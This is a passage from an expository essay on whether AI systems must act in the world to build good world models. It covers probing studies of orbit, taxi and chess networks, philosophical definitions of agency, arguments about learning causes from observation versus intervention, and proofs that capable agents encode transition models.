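These two changes gave accurate orbits but still not Newton. With 100 past positions to look at, the network encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The third change was to let it see only the two latest positions. For small time steps Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

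rₙ₊₁ ≈ 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ + aₙ(Δt)², with aₙ = −GM·rₙ/|rₙ|³.

Here r is the planet's position, a its acceleration and M the mass of the sun. The term 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ is where the planet would be next if it kept moving in a straight line, and the rest is the effect of gravity. Newton's method therefore needs only two positions, while fitting an ellipse works much better with many. With this restriction, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, and the encoding of the ellipse became worse.

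The network still learned only from recorded orbits, so the fault lay in its design rather than in passive data. This is evidence against part 2 of the agency claim, at least for this kind of problem, but it is limited. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they gave every sun the same mass. The masses varied in the original data, where the network would need at least three positions because a sun's mass can't be worked out from two. The paper's evidence for the force comes only from probes. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the activations or run the inductive bias probe, and they only speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

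Networks with this restriction also predicted orbits less accurately than networks with longer contexts, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's ellipses. Data that ellipses don't fit, such as the orbits of spacecraft that fire their engines, would change that. An agent could produce such data by firing the engines itself, but a network could also learn from someone else's flight records.

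### From small networks to frontier models

The taxi, chess and orbit networks were far smaller than today's leading language models. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, and each was trained on a single kind of sequence. The tests isolate passive prediction and show that a network can predict very well without having the right structure, but they don't show that larger models trained on broader data must have the same fault. Larger networks also don't always do better. When Beckmann and colleagues compared taxi networks, a narrower network trained on random walks completed 96.7% of its test rides without an illegal turn, compared with 91.5% for the large one.

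Frontier models also have advantages that these networks lacked. Their training text contains Newton's law, the rules of chess and written directions for Manhattan, so they don't have to infer all of this from raw sequences. They can also write out a board before choosing a move, or run a program to check the move, whereas the small networks had to answer immediately.

The few direct tests on general-purpose models found similar faults, but those models are now old. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different further clues after each set, so it scored only 0.21 on compression. A version of Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 0.53.

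In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models could surely have stated Newton's law. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, though, and producing hundreds of values in one reply also tests sustained arithmetic. The researchers couldn't run the full inductive bias probe, because it requires fine-tuning and these models are proprietary.

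All of these tests need a known answer for comparison, such as a street plan, the rules of a game or a law of physics. In most cases where people want a model of reality, no such answer is available. Interactive tests in unfamiliar environments partly solve this problem, because the tester writes the rules and the model has to discover them.

Ordinary text probably has gaps like those in the efficient routes and the human games, but it also contains accident reports, accounts of failed experiments and forum posts about crashed programs. These describe many mistakes of the kind that a log of efficient taxi rides leaves out.

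## What would make a system truly agentic

The taxi, chess and orbit networks all learned from records of what someone or something else had done. According to the agency claim, a system that acted for itself would do far better, provided it was "truly" agentic. People disagree about what that takes. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described language models as "agency without intelligence", while Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that the same models are not autonomous agents.

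People who call a system truly agentic may have any of five properties in mind:

1. It has goals.
2. It acts on an environment.
3. It gets feedback, so that what it observes next depends on what it did.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the episode (one task, say, or one conversation) is over.
5. It has something at stake, because it will cease to exist if it acts badly enough.

A system can have some of these without the others. A thermostat has a target temperature, switches a boiler on and off, and measures the result, but it never learns anything. Sutton's argument for acting depends mostly on feedback and lasting learning, while some philosophers care far more about what is at stake for the system.

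### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive of the main definitions. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he called something an intentional system if people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His main example was a chess computer. Its opponent could try to predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but neither method is practical in a real game. The opponent does better to work out the best move for a player with the computer's goals and information, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

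Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, added that any system whose behaviour this method predicts "reliably and voluminously" really does have beliefs. By this standard, people, clams, chess computers and, in a very thin sense, thermostats have beliefs, but the lectern in his lecture room does not. Saying that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts nothing that people didn't already know.

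By this standard, a language model that repairs a program is an agent, because the easiest way to predict its next command is to ask what someone who wanted the tests to pass would do. A base model is harder to classify, because the beliefs and desires that best predict its next words belong to whoever seems to be writing the text, and so change with the prompt.

Dennett also gave a reason to expect that more contact with the world produces a richer model of it. A thermostat's states are hardly about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank. Suppose engineers give it a camera to spot shivering people, teach it some geography and have it buy the fuel. The device would then work in very few other settings, and its internal organisation would come to mirror its surroundings. But only buying fuel is an action, while the camera and the geography are sources of information.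 The argument therefore supports the value of rich connections to the world in general, but it doesn't show how much of the mirroring depends on acting.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett explains why an animal is a better candidate than a thermostat. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to different sensory inputs, and a purely physiological description wouldn't reveal what these behaviours have in common, whereas everything a thermostat does has one simple mechanical explanation.

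### Responding to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. The definition is meant to be testable by experiment. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, then

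P(cheese) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Now the experimenters change q to 0.1 and run enough trials for the mouse to find out. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left. It should also switch sides if p, and not q, fell below 0.5.

Kenton and colleagues also use switches like these to identify what the agent wants. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, changes in the ice should stop affecting its choice. That would show that the mouse had been after the cheese and not a particular square.

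Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning and then frozen generally isn't an agent, while the training process that produced it is.

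Current language models are hard to classify by this test. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a human that the consequences of an action have changed. The same is true of a language model. If a command that used to delete files now archives them, and the manual has been updated, a model with frozen weights can read the manual and change its plan. To the extent that it does, it passes the test within that task.

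This definition is hard to use as a test of the agency claim for two reasons. First, whether a system counts as an agent depends on which variables the analyst includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Second, a system can't adapt to what its actions do unless something in it registers their effects. Under this definition, then, every agent has a small part of a causal model, which makes the claim partly true by definition rather than because of anything the agent learns. Proofs are needed to show how much more an agent must contain. Some of them concern goal-conditioned policies, which take the goal as an input.

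### Keeping oneself in existence

Enactivists, who hold that minds share their basic organisation with living things, set the strictest requirements. Barandiaran and Almendros use a 2009 definition with three conditions. An agent must produce and sustain itself as something separate from its environment (*individuality*). Its need to sustain itself must make some things good for it and others bad (*normativity*). And it must regulate its interactions with the environment according to those norms, so that it is the source of what it does (*interactional asymmetry*). When a nurse turns a hospital patient over in bed, for example, the patient may benefit but isn't the source of the movement.

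A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane and chemical network that make it up, sugar sustains them and poisons damage them, and it moves towards sugar and away from poisons. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT fails the first two. People and machines outside it keep it running, its developers set the standard it is trained to meet, and answering badly doesn't put it at risk of breaking down. It partly meets the third, interactional asymmetry, because it takes its own output back in as input, and memory and tools extend this.

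They add that such models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. This is no longer true of a model that runs its own tests, sees them fail and rewrites the code. An enactivist can reply that the goal of passing the tests still comes from someone else.

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) explain why having something at stake might improve how a system deals with the world. A system that knows many facts has to find the few that matter now, and researchers have struggled to build that sensitivity into an internal model. They argue that an organism doesn't have to search this way because it already perceives its surroundings in terms of its needs. Because machines that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to build, they discuss robots with self-sustaining habits of perceiving and moving, and propose to model these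 with active inference, a mathematical theory of how systems choose actions.

But a system's needs also narrow what it models. The bacterium meets the strictest definition of agency but responds to little more than a few chemicals. A language model can explain the bacterium's metabolism even though it doesn't meet that definition. Having something at stake is not enough for a good model of reality, though it might still improve a system that already had a large memory and rich senses, as animals do.

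### Five test cases

The table applies the five properties and the three definitions to five systems. Some verdicts extend a definition to a system its source doesn't discuss. The chess engine is a conventional one with a fixed program.

| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Model that only completes text | Model trained to use tools | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | One, from its owner | One, from its programmers | Only those of the writers it imitates | From training and the prompt | Its own |
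| Acts on an environment | Yes | Yes, a board | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gets feedback | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning that lasts | No | No | None after pre-training | In training; later only through stored notes | Yes |
| Something at stake | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agent for Dennett? | Barely | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Agent for Kenton and colleagues? | Only with its designers | Only with its programmers | No | Within a task, if it adapts | Yes |
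| Agent for Barandiaran and Almendros? | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The definitions classify animals the same way but differ most on the model trained to use tools, which is the system people now argue about. Engineers usually use a working definition. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* counts something as an agent if it acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt its policy. It describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the program that calls the model in a loop, runs its tools and keeps track of the state of the task. Whether a tool-using model meets this definition depends largely on whether its policy has to change permanently or only until the task ends.

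### How far current systems go

A system that acts alone has to complete many steps without anyone correcting it. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a cake recipe carried out with 98% accuracy, which could still leave eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If every step succeeds 98% of the time and one error ruins the cake, the cook has about an even chance of completing 34 steps without one.

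METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, most of them in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

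So the leading models can pursue a goal, act and use feedback through a long task, though they still fail half the time at these lengths. The horizon is weaker evidence of how well they model the world, since a model may finish a long programming task because its training text covered the software thoroughly. It may also remember nothing of that task when the next one starts.

Current agents differ most from animals in lasting learning because, as Sutton complained, a model's weights stay fixed once a company releases it. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Engineers give agents similar help. *Agentic Large Language Models* covers three kinds of memory: further training of the weights, long contexts with summaries of earlier material, and information stores that the system explicitly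 manages.

What notes allow a system to predict matters more than whether they count as learning. If a language model driving around the town writes down that Mill Street floods after heavy rain, and reads the note on the next wet morning, its forecast improves just as it would if its weights had changed. However, the note helps only if the harness finds it at the right time. Notes also have the same gaps as other text. A driver can learn to feel the tyres begin to slip, but that feeling is hard to describe in a note, and a change in the weights would probably help more.

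### A version that could fail

With so many definitions available, a defender of the agency claim can protect it from any result. Suppose a language model trained to use tools predicts an unfamiliar environment very well. This looks like evidence that language models can have good world models, but the defender can reply that a system which learned by acting is no longer a language model. If the training made no difference, the defender can say that the system was never truly agentic. If the system succeeds at its tasks but predicts no better than a model trained on text, the defender can give either reply.

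Critics of the claim can avoid refutation in a similar way. If they credit every success of a tool-using model to its earlier training on text, no result could show that acting had helped.

To prevent this, both sides have to define their terms before they see the results. "Truly agentic" could mean having the first four properties: goals, actions, feedback and learning that lasts, whether in the weights or in notes. This definition will not satisfy enactivists because it leaves out the fifth, but nobody has built a machine with that property, so tests of present systems can neither support nor refute a claim that requires it.

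The comparison could then start with two copies of one of today's language models and an environment that is new to both. One copy chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals and keeps what it learns. The other studies records of what people or programs did in the same environment. Both get the same amount of experience and computation. Afterwards, both predict the results of actions that neither has seen, including in parts of the environment that neither has encountered. The test should score predictions rather than success at tasks, because the Breakout player showed that a system can win without learning anything general.

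The agency claim passes if the copy that acted makes at most half as many errors as the untouched original, and also clearly fewer than the copy that studied records. If the copy that acted beats only the original, new information helped, but acting wasn't needed to get it. "Half" is an arbitrary threshold for "far better", but any threshold will do if people agree on it beforehand. The model that knew 700 of the town's 1,000 junctions and learned 30 more by driving would fail, because it would have to know 850 to halve its errors.

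## The argument that a system must act to learn causes

The main theoretical reason to expect a copy of a language model that acts to predict better than one that studies records has to do with cause and effect. In outline, the argument is this:

1. A good world model is causal, because it has to predict what would happen if someone changed something.
2. Observation alone generally leaves open what causes what.
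3. Only acting settles it.
4. Language models only observe.
5. Therefore language models can't have a good world model unless they start to act.

The first premise has some mathematical support. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that copes well enough with changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Most of the dispute is about the other three premises.

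### Reading a barometer and pushing its needle

Say that air pressure is low on a quarter of all days. A low-pressure day brings a storm with probability 0.8, other days never do, and the needle of a barometer always follows the pressure. Anyone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability

P(storm | needle low) = 0.8.

Now someone opens the case every morning and forces the needle down, whatever the weather. This doesn't change the pressure, so the chance of a storm is the same as on any other day:

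P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2.

Suppose an observer who has never heard of air pressure has kept a diary of barometer needle readings and storms for years. Out of every 100 days, the diary has 20 with a low needle and a storm, 5 with a low needle and no storm, and 75 with neither. Something hidden might both move the needle and cause storms, or the needle itself might cause storms. If someone forced the needle down on 100 days, there would be about 20 storms under the hidden-cause theory and about 80 under the needle theory. But both theories predict the same diary, so another ten years of entries wouldn't help the observer choose between them.

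Adding the radio report to the traffic log corrected the forecast in the town with the jammed bridge. Adding the pressure to this diary wouldn't be enough, because the needle always matches the pressure. The diary would also need days when something broke that link, so that the needle was low while the pressure was high.

But the observer doesn't have to be the one who breaks the link between the needle and the weather. A faulty needle that sometimes sticks would be enough, and so would a few notes in the diary that a child had pushed the needle down and the weather had stayed fine. People also learned that the Moon raises the tides without ever moving it. So the premise that only acting settles causes is too strong if it means that the learner must act.

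Acting can also fail to show what causes what. Suppose a sailor's knee aches whenever the air pressure is low, and he pushes the barometer needle down whenever it aches. Storms will follow 80% of his pushes, and he may well conclude that he causes them. An experiment works only if the experimenter's choices don't depend on the hidden cause, which is why researchers randomize those choices.

### Active inference

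Some neuroscientists and philosophers use the theory of active inference to argue that a system must act to learn causes. According to this theory, the brain has a probabilistic model of what causes its sensations and uses it to predict what it will sense next. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a prediction turns out wrong, the organism can revise the model or act to make the prediction come true. For example, someone whose brain predicts a body temperature of about 37°C, but who senses cold, may shiver or ask for a blanket.

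Organisms also act just to find things out. Di Paolo and colleagues add that people are drawn to situations where their errors shrink faster than they expected, such as a sudoku puzzle that is hard but not too hard. A learner like this would in effect choose its own experiments and move on once it had nothing more to learn from them.

Pre-training also reduces prediction errors, so the theory doesn't by itself separate language models from brains. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, argue that the difference is in what the models must predict. An organism's model must predict and control what the organism will sense as a result of its own actions. The organism therefore constantly intervenes in the world, and every intervention tests its model. They think genuine understanding requires these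 interventions, which the passive models of generative AI don't make.

This explains well how animals learn what their actions do, but it doesn't show that acting is the only way to learn this. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, allow that agency may be unnecessary if the training data are large and diverse enough to cover every relevant contingency. But they worry that a system trained on human data could never go beyond what people know and express.

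They also write that the brain's main task is to build a model that supports useful interaction, which needn't be an accurate map of the world. As with the bacterium, having needs may therefore narrow a model as well as improve it.

### Sutton and Silver on experience

Sutton's complaint that language models can't predict what will happen is mainly that they don't check their predictions against what happens. A learner that acts finds out whether its prediction was right and can correct itself. Patel objected that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say next and get a prediction. Sutton replied that the model would only be answering a question, and wouldn't change if the user said something it hadn't predicted.

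That describes a released chatbot better than it describes pre-training. When a model gives a low probability to an outcome the text reports, pre-training corrects it. This check depends on the writer noticing the outcome, getting it right and thinking it worth mentioning.

Sutton also pointed to infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone to copy, and to squirrels, which learn about their world without schooling. Patel answered with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. But people learn most of what they know about medicine or engines from others, even if copying may play only a small part in a squirrel's life.

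Sutton also makes a historical argument with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton write that an agent without such contact with the world will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

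Silver and Sutton make a similar point about training on human ratings. If experts rate cake recipes only by reading them, their ratings can't teach a system that a recipe they found unpromising makes a good cake. Ratings from people who ate the cake could. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from measured results like these over months or years. For example, a health assistant would predict how its advice to join a gym will change someone's heart rate and sleep, then correct its world model if the prediction was wrong.

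One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence that practice improves skill, but little evidence about learning causes. Sutton himself told Patel that mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas people have to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

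The argument from history shows that somebody had to experiment, but not that every learner must. Students now learn quantum mechanics from textbooks, and most never repeat the experiments that led to it. The echo-chamber objection is therefore strongest for discoveries nobody has made yet, and much weaker as a reason to think language models have a poor grasp of what people already know.

Silver is now trying to do without any human data. His company's agents learn by reinforcement learning alone, with no pre-training, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company. If such an agent came to predict everyday events better than language models do, the agency claim would have very strong support.

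### Kittens in a carousel

The best-known experiment on acting and perception is much older. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day inside a striped drum. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around a central post. A bar connected the harness to a basket on the other side of the post, which carried the second kitten through the same movements. Both kittens saw nearly the same stripes go by, but only the walking kitten's own movements changed what it saw.

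Held and Hein then lowered each kitten towards a surface, which normally makes a kitten stretch out its paws. They also placed it on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked stretched out their paws and kept to the shallow side. The kittens that had ridden in the basket didn't stretch out their paws and chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one, but they caught up after a couple of days of moving around freely in the light.

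Later researchers doubted that movement itself made the difference, since a kitten in a basket also has less reason to pay attention. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that couldn't move around but had toy cars to watch also learned to avoid the drop. The riding kittens may also have seen depth perfectly well but failed because they hadn't learned to use it to guide their paws.

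The experiment also has limited bearing on language models. The kitten in the basket saw the stripes move but had no information about the steps that moved them. A text that describes both what someone did and what happened next gives a passive learner the information about actions that the kitten lacked.

A machine version of the experiment supplied that half in 2021. Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney had one network learn Atari games by playing them, and trained a second network of the same design on the first one's experience, including its actions and rewards. The second network usually played much worse. If the first network overrated a move, it tried the move and the result corrected the error, but nothing in the data corrected the second network's own mistakes. This is better evidence for acting than the kitten experiment, but a game score measures how well a network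 chooses moves, and a network can choose badly even with a good model of the game.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the fullest reply to the argument in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They agree that observation alone generally isn't enough to find causes, except in a few cases where researchers can make strong assumptions about the data. But they argue that a language model's training text also records interventions, because it includes scientific articles and accounts of debugging in which someone changed something and wrote down the result. They point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental when someone else reads the paper.

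They also argue that a passive learner can pick up the method of experimenting and later use it on something its data didn't cover. Suppose every record shows an expert who first sets each variable in turn to see what it affects, then uses the results to reach a goal. Setting each variable in turn is easy to copy. A system that does this in a new situation will have all the information the expert would have had, so nothing in principle prevents it from finding the causes there. The system doesn't need to have acted during training, as long as it can act afterwards.

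Lampinen and colleagues tested this argument with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. In each episode, an expert first had five steps, enough to set each variable once to 4 or −4 and see how the others responded. It then had to make a given variable as high as possible. The researchers trained a network only to imitate records of the expert.

In all of those records, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although a common cause could still make the two correlate. The researchers then let the network act in episodes where the strongest influence on E ran through D. If the network had only memorised which variables affect which, it should have ignored D. Instead it did its five experiments and then earned close to the best possible reward.

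Simpler rules could have earned some of that reward, such as repeating whichever action had preceded the highest value of E, or choosing the variable that correlated best with E. The network's choices matched the best strategy significantly more closely than they matched any of the four rules the researchers tried. In a version with ten variables, only five of them relevant in any episode, the network experimented on just those five, even in combinations absent from its training data.

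This is a good answer to critics such as Moritz Willig and Matej Zečević, who hold that language models only recite causal facts from their training text. No record contained D's effect on E, so the network had to find it by experiment. In follow-up tests, Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that watching the variables without setting them wasn't enough.

They then tested a real language model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. It had trained only on next-word prediction, so it is a fair test of passive learning. The task involved objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features mattered, but the model wasn't told which. The goal was to pick the object that was unique in that feature. The model could first change some objects and see which choices earned a reward.

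Chinchilla's prompt contained four worked episodes in which only two of the three features mattered, while the test depended on the third. The model could still discover this by experiment and then choose correctly, but only if the worked episodes included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues had selected worked episodes that helped the model with the two familiar features, and the model chose from a list of options instead of inventing its own experiments. The result shows that passive training can be enough for this kind of task, but doesn't establish that it usually is.

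Explanations also helped passive learners in another way. In one set of training records, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about either shape or colour chose by the explained feature when later tests put the unique features on different objects. Similarly, someone who reads that the needle only follows the pressure can rule out a theory that they couldn't rule out from the diary.

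Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that active learning can be substantially more effective or efficient than passive learning in people, animals and machines, and they cite Held and Hein's kittens. They expect models with some active training to generally develop more robust causal strategies than purely passive ones. Their tests involved a handful of variables, no feedback loops and an expert who experimented perfectly, whereas people who write about their experiments online often do them badly or leave out the ones that failed.

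The claim that a system must act to learn causes is strongest for causal links that nobody has tested and written about. Even Lampinen and colleagues' networks had to act to learn those. The claim that language models only observe is weaker, because they read about other people's experiments and can run their own if given tools.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A passively trained model that starts to act can run into a different problem. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert will correctly predict a prize whichever box the expert opens.

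Now the model has to choose a box itself. With no information about where the prize is, it picks box 1 at random and then predicts with certainty that box 1 contains the prize, though the right probability is one half. The model has treated its own guess as if it came from someone who knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion.

The difference shows up in how the model should update its probabilities. Let θ be the hidden fact (here, where the prize is), a the action and o the outcome. After an expert's action, the rule is

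P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a),

and after the model's own action it is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) is the evidence about θ that the choice provides. It belongs in the calculation if the person choosing knew something about θ, but it must be left out if the model chose.

Ortega and colleagues give another example with five slot machines, which shows how much damage the extra factor can do. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that has learned all this, but doesn't know which machine is best, gives each a probability of 20%. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses. Correctly updated, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls to

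0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 8%.

If the model counts its own choice as the expert's, it gets

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 33%.

The model has lost, yet it now rates the machine more highly than before. A model that updated this way settled on a bad machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds. When the researchers left out the extra factor, the model found the best machine in all three runs.

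The same thing can happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer says there are only tacos, and the chatbot agrees. When asked again, it goes back to cheeseburgers, because it treats its own earlier statement as a report from someone who had seen the menu. The effect is small when the conversation contains plenty of other evidence, such as a pasted copy of the menu. It gets worse if the chatbot's statements end up on the web and then in a training set, because training on them reinforces the mistake.

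Training a model on the results of its own actions addresses the problem in the training data. If the model opens boxes at random and trains on what it finds, half of them contain frogs, so it learns to expect a prize half the time. Its choices did not depend on where the prize was, so the new data contain no link between the two.

Ortega and colleagues propose using a live expert to teach the model how to choose as well. The model makes its own choice and the game continues from there, but the expert also shows what it would have done at that point, and training makes the expert's choice more probable. Over many games, the model learns not to treat its own past choices as evidence and to rely on their results instead. Reinforcement learning with tools needs no such expert. If a model assumes that a file exists and its command fails, the attempt gets a lower score, which should make the model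 less likely to rely on its own assumptions.

Recorded demonstrations generally can't replace this kind of training. If the model opens box 2 in a game where the expert opened box 1, the record doesn't contain what would have happened next. A record of another game that starts with box 2 can't supply the missing outcome, since the expert opened box 2 in that game because the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the records include every possible sequence of play.

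The networks in the five-variable experiment probably avoided it because their expert had no inside information. The expert worked out the causal links from its own experiments, which were in the record, so the networks had the reasons for every choice. Text is a safe guide to causes where writers give their reasons, and least safe where people acted on something they didn't write down, as the town's drivers did when they chose their routes by the traffic news.

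## Proofs that a capable agent must contain a world model

The agency claim assumes that agents have good models of the world, but some agents seem to manage without one. Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that all intelligent behaviour could come from machines that repeatedly sense and act. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept that later work has largely supported Brooks, since engineers have built agents that handle many tasks without an explicit model. But they prove that an agent with broad enough abilities must still contain a world model.

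People often cite the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, for the same conclusion. Its usual summary is that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, it actually shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted that policy as the model, but a deterministic policy can give the same response in every state. If a canal stays steadiest with its gate shut, whatever the river is doing, a keeper who never opens the gate is a perfect regulator and needn't know anything about the river.

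### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues require more of the agent. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent can also get from any state to any other, which rules out worlds where it can do irreversible damage.

The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns the next action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has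 to judge which option is more likely to work.

The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds).

If the best possible agent reaches a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must reach it at least 45% of the time.

Theorem 1 says that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

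|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and an event with P = 0.5, the error bound is 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201, so halving the bound takes about four times the depth. Greater depth can also compensate for a lower success rate. An agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on goals of depth 501 has the same bound of 0.10 as the perfect agent at depth 51.

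The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability. The theorem therefore allows even a perfect agent at that depth to treat a crash that happens once in a hundred turns as impossible.

### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof describes a procedure that needs no access to the agent's activations, unlike probing. Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a car is to get round an icy corner when it turns left, and the true probability is 0.7. She gives the agent a goal with two halves:

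- sound the horn first, then try the turn 25 times and make it at most k times; or
- flash the lights first, then try the turn 25 times and make it more than k times.

The agent commits itself to one half with its first action. If k is 10, it should flash the lights, because it will almost certainly make the turn more than ten times. If k is 24, it should sound the horn. A perfect agent switches when the chance of at most k successes passes one half. That chance is 49% for k = 17 and 66% for k = 18, so the agent switches at 18, and the tester's estimate is

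P̂ = (18 − ½) / 25 = 0.70.

The tester needs to see only the agent's first actions, so she never has to watch the car attempt the turn. Each of the 25 tries counts as two sub-goals (get to the corner and turn, then end up in the right place), and the first action brings the depth to 51. An imperfect agent may choose the less likely half as long as its chance isn't too far below the other's. With δ = 0.5, the agent could switch at 17, 18 or 19, which would give estimates between 0.66 and 0.74. The tester recovers the whole transition model by repeating this for every state, action and result.

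A robot of the kind Brooks had in mind can't succeed here just by looking. However closely it inspects the corner, it has to choose between the horn and the lights before the first try, so it needs a forecast. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that only has to avoid bumping into walls, or to the taxi network trained on shortest paths, which usually found the best route despite a very poor map. For the theorem to apply, that network would have had to do well on goals that sent it down any given street repeatedly.

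Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right first action for every such goal would also satisfy the theorem, just as Ned Block's table of conversations would pass a test of conversation. The result is about how much information an agent has and does not settle whether it understands anything.

### Agents that look one step ahead

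The bound is uninformative at depth 1, and Theorem 2 shows that no better proof could fix this. The theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, meaning goals that the next state must satisfy. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices don't narrow down any transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

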